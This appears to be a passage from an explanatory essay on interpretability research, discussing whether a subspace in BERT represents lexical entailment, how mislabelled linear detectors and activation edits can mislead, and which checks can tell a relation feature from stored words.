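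In the ordinary circuit, an experimenter can set the value for the first pair to "match". In the one-step circuit, changing the unused record does nothing, so to get the same effect the experimenter has to replace the rule that produces the answer with one that depends only on the second pair. If the first pair does match, this replacement doesn't change the circuit's answer. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the one-step circuit in a sense represents sameness, through an operation on the circuit rather than a stored value.

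BERT would be a less extreme case. If it stores two words, an experimenter can set the relation to "forward" by putting in "pug" and "dog", without changing BERT's rules. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that a set of possible states can serve as a representation. In BERT, the set of all states that hold a pair like "pug, dog" or "elm, tree" would represent "forward".

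The operation view requires one operation to serve many words, and BERT may not meet that condition. Nobody has located the part of BERT that does the comparing. BERT might use a single comparison, or separate ones for dogs, buildings and trees, which would be closer to the memorised table. Researchers could look for the attention heads and neurons that matter for "pug, dog", disable them, and check whether BERT also gets worse at "elm, tree". If it didn't, the case for a general operation would be much weaker.

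### Prediction as the test

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the finding by Sutter and colleagues that, with no limits on the translation, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. They argue that an algorithm can be implemented in this minimal sense and still explain very little. A good explanation also helps to predict what the system will do in new situations.

They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do the task with shapes and arrows. If the child can't, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented at most sameness among the pictures used in the test.

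There is some evidence that knowing a network's internal variables helps with such predictions. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger, Harding and Icard, used causally relevant variables to predict how language models would handle variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two others, and a variant might give the prices in Turkish lira.

By this standard, the claim "BERT has the concept of entailment" is useful to the extent that it predicts BERT's labels for unfamiliar words, unrelated pairs and other kinds of sentence. The operation view seems adequate for that purpose, because a reliable comparison gives the right labels wherever in the network it happens. The stored-state view is more useful for monitoring or editing the network's internal state, since the contents of that state then matter as much as the label.

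### A detector with the wrong name

An insurer might use a language model to decide whether a policy that covers vehicles covers a claim for a moped. Engineers might train a linear detector on the model's vectors to identify whether the model treats the claimed item as a kind of covered item, and label the detector "entailment".

Suppose the vectors encode the two words, and the detector has learned to score how specific the claimed item is and how general the covered item is. It adds the two scores and predicts entailment if the total is at least 3, a threshold invented for this example.

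| Claimed item | Covered item | Detector's total | Detector reports | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moped | vehicle | 2 + 2 = 4 | entailment | entailment |
| vehicle | moped | 0 + 0 = 0 | no entailment | no entailment |
| pug | vehicle | 2 + 2 = 4 | entailment | no entailment |
| velomobile | vehicle | 0 + 2 = 2 | no entailment | entailment |

The detector looks perfect on the first two rows because they resemble the training data. It fails on "pug, vehicle" because it never checks whether the two words are related. It fails on "velomobile", a pedal-powered vehicle with a shell, because it hasn't learned how specific that word is. The model may have answered both correctly. A detector that read a stored relation would output the model's answer, right or wrong, but this one computes its own answer from the words.

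Editing brings a different problem, which is that a fix can have side effects. Suppose the model wrongly classifies a velomobile as not a vehicle, and an engineer corrects this by copying the "entailment" subspace from the moped claim. The model now accepts the claim, so the edit appears to work, but the subspace also carried the word "moped". The model may then apply the rules for mopeds or write to the customer about a moped. The RAVEL benchmark exposed the same kind of side effect in facts about cities.

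The fix would also apply only to that one claim. If later layers make the comparison, copying new words into one input does not repair it, and the next velomobile claim will fail too.

### Checks before naming a feature

Some checks can distinguish a feature that represents a relation from one that represents two words. The predictions below assume that the network itself answers the test items correctly.

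| Check | If the feature holds the relation | If it holds the two words |
|---|---|---|
| Recombine true pairs into false ones, such as "pug, vehicle" | a linear probe rejects them | a linear probe accepts many of them |
| Leave whole categories out of the probe's training | accuracy stays high | accuracy may drop sharply |
| Add the feature to a linear probe that already has both words | it helps with recombined pairs | it helps little |
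| Copy the feature from a different pair with the same relation | no answer changes | answers about the particular words may change |
| Copy part of the feature where word and relation predict different labels | the label never follows the copied word | the label follows the copied word |

The checks that use only probes are easy to run and are the best ones to start with, but they can't show that the network uses the feature. The two checks that copy the feature can show this, provided that some copies from pairs with the opposite relation change the answer. If no copy changes the answer, later layers may be ignoring the feature.

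Testing BERT on the same relation with different words requires a second task, such as naming the animal in the sentence. A failed search for a word in the partial copy is convincing only if the same method can find a word where it is known to be present, such as in that word's own vector.

None of these checks shows that a feature serves more than one task. To show that, researchers would have to test the subspace found with MoNLI, without further training, on questions like "Is a pug a kind of dog?"

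If only some of the checks are possible, researchers can use a narrower name. The published evidence would support calling the layer 9 subspace "information that determines the direction of entailment between related nouns in MoNLI". That is clumsier than "lexical entailment", but it doesn't imply that the subspace works on unrelated nouns such as "pug, vehicle".
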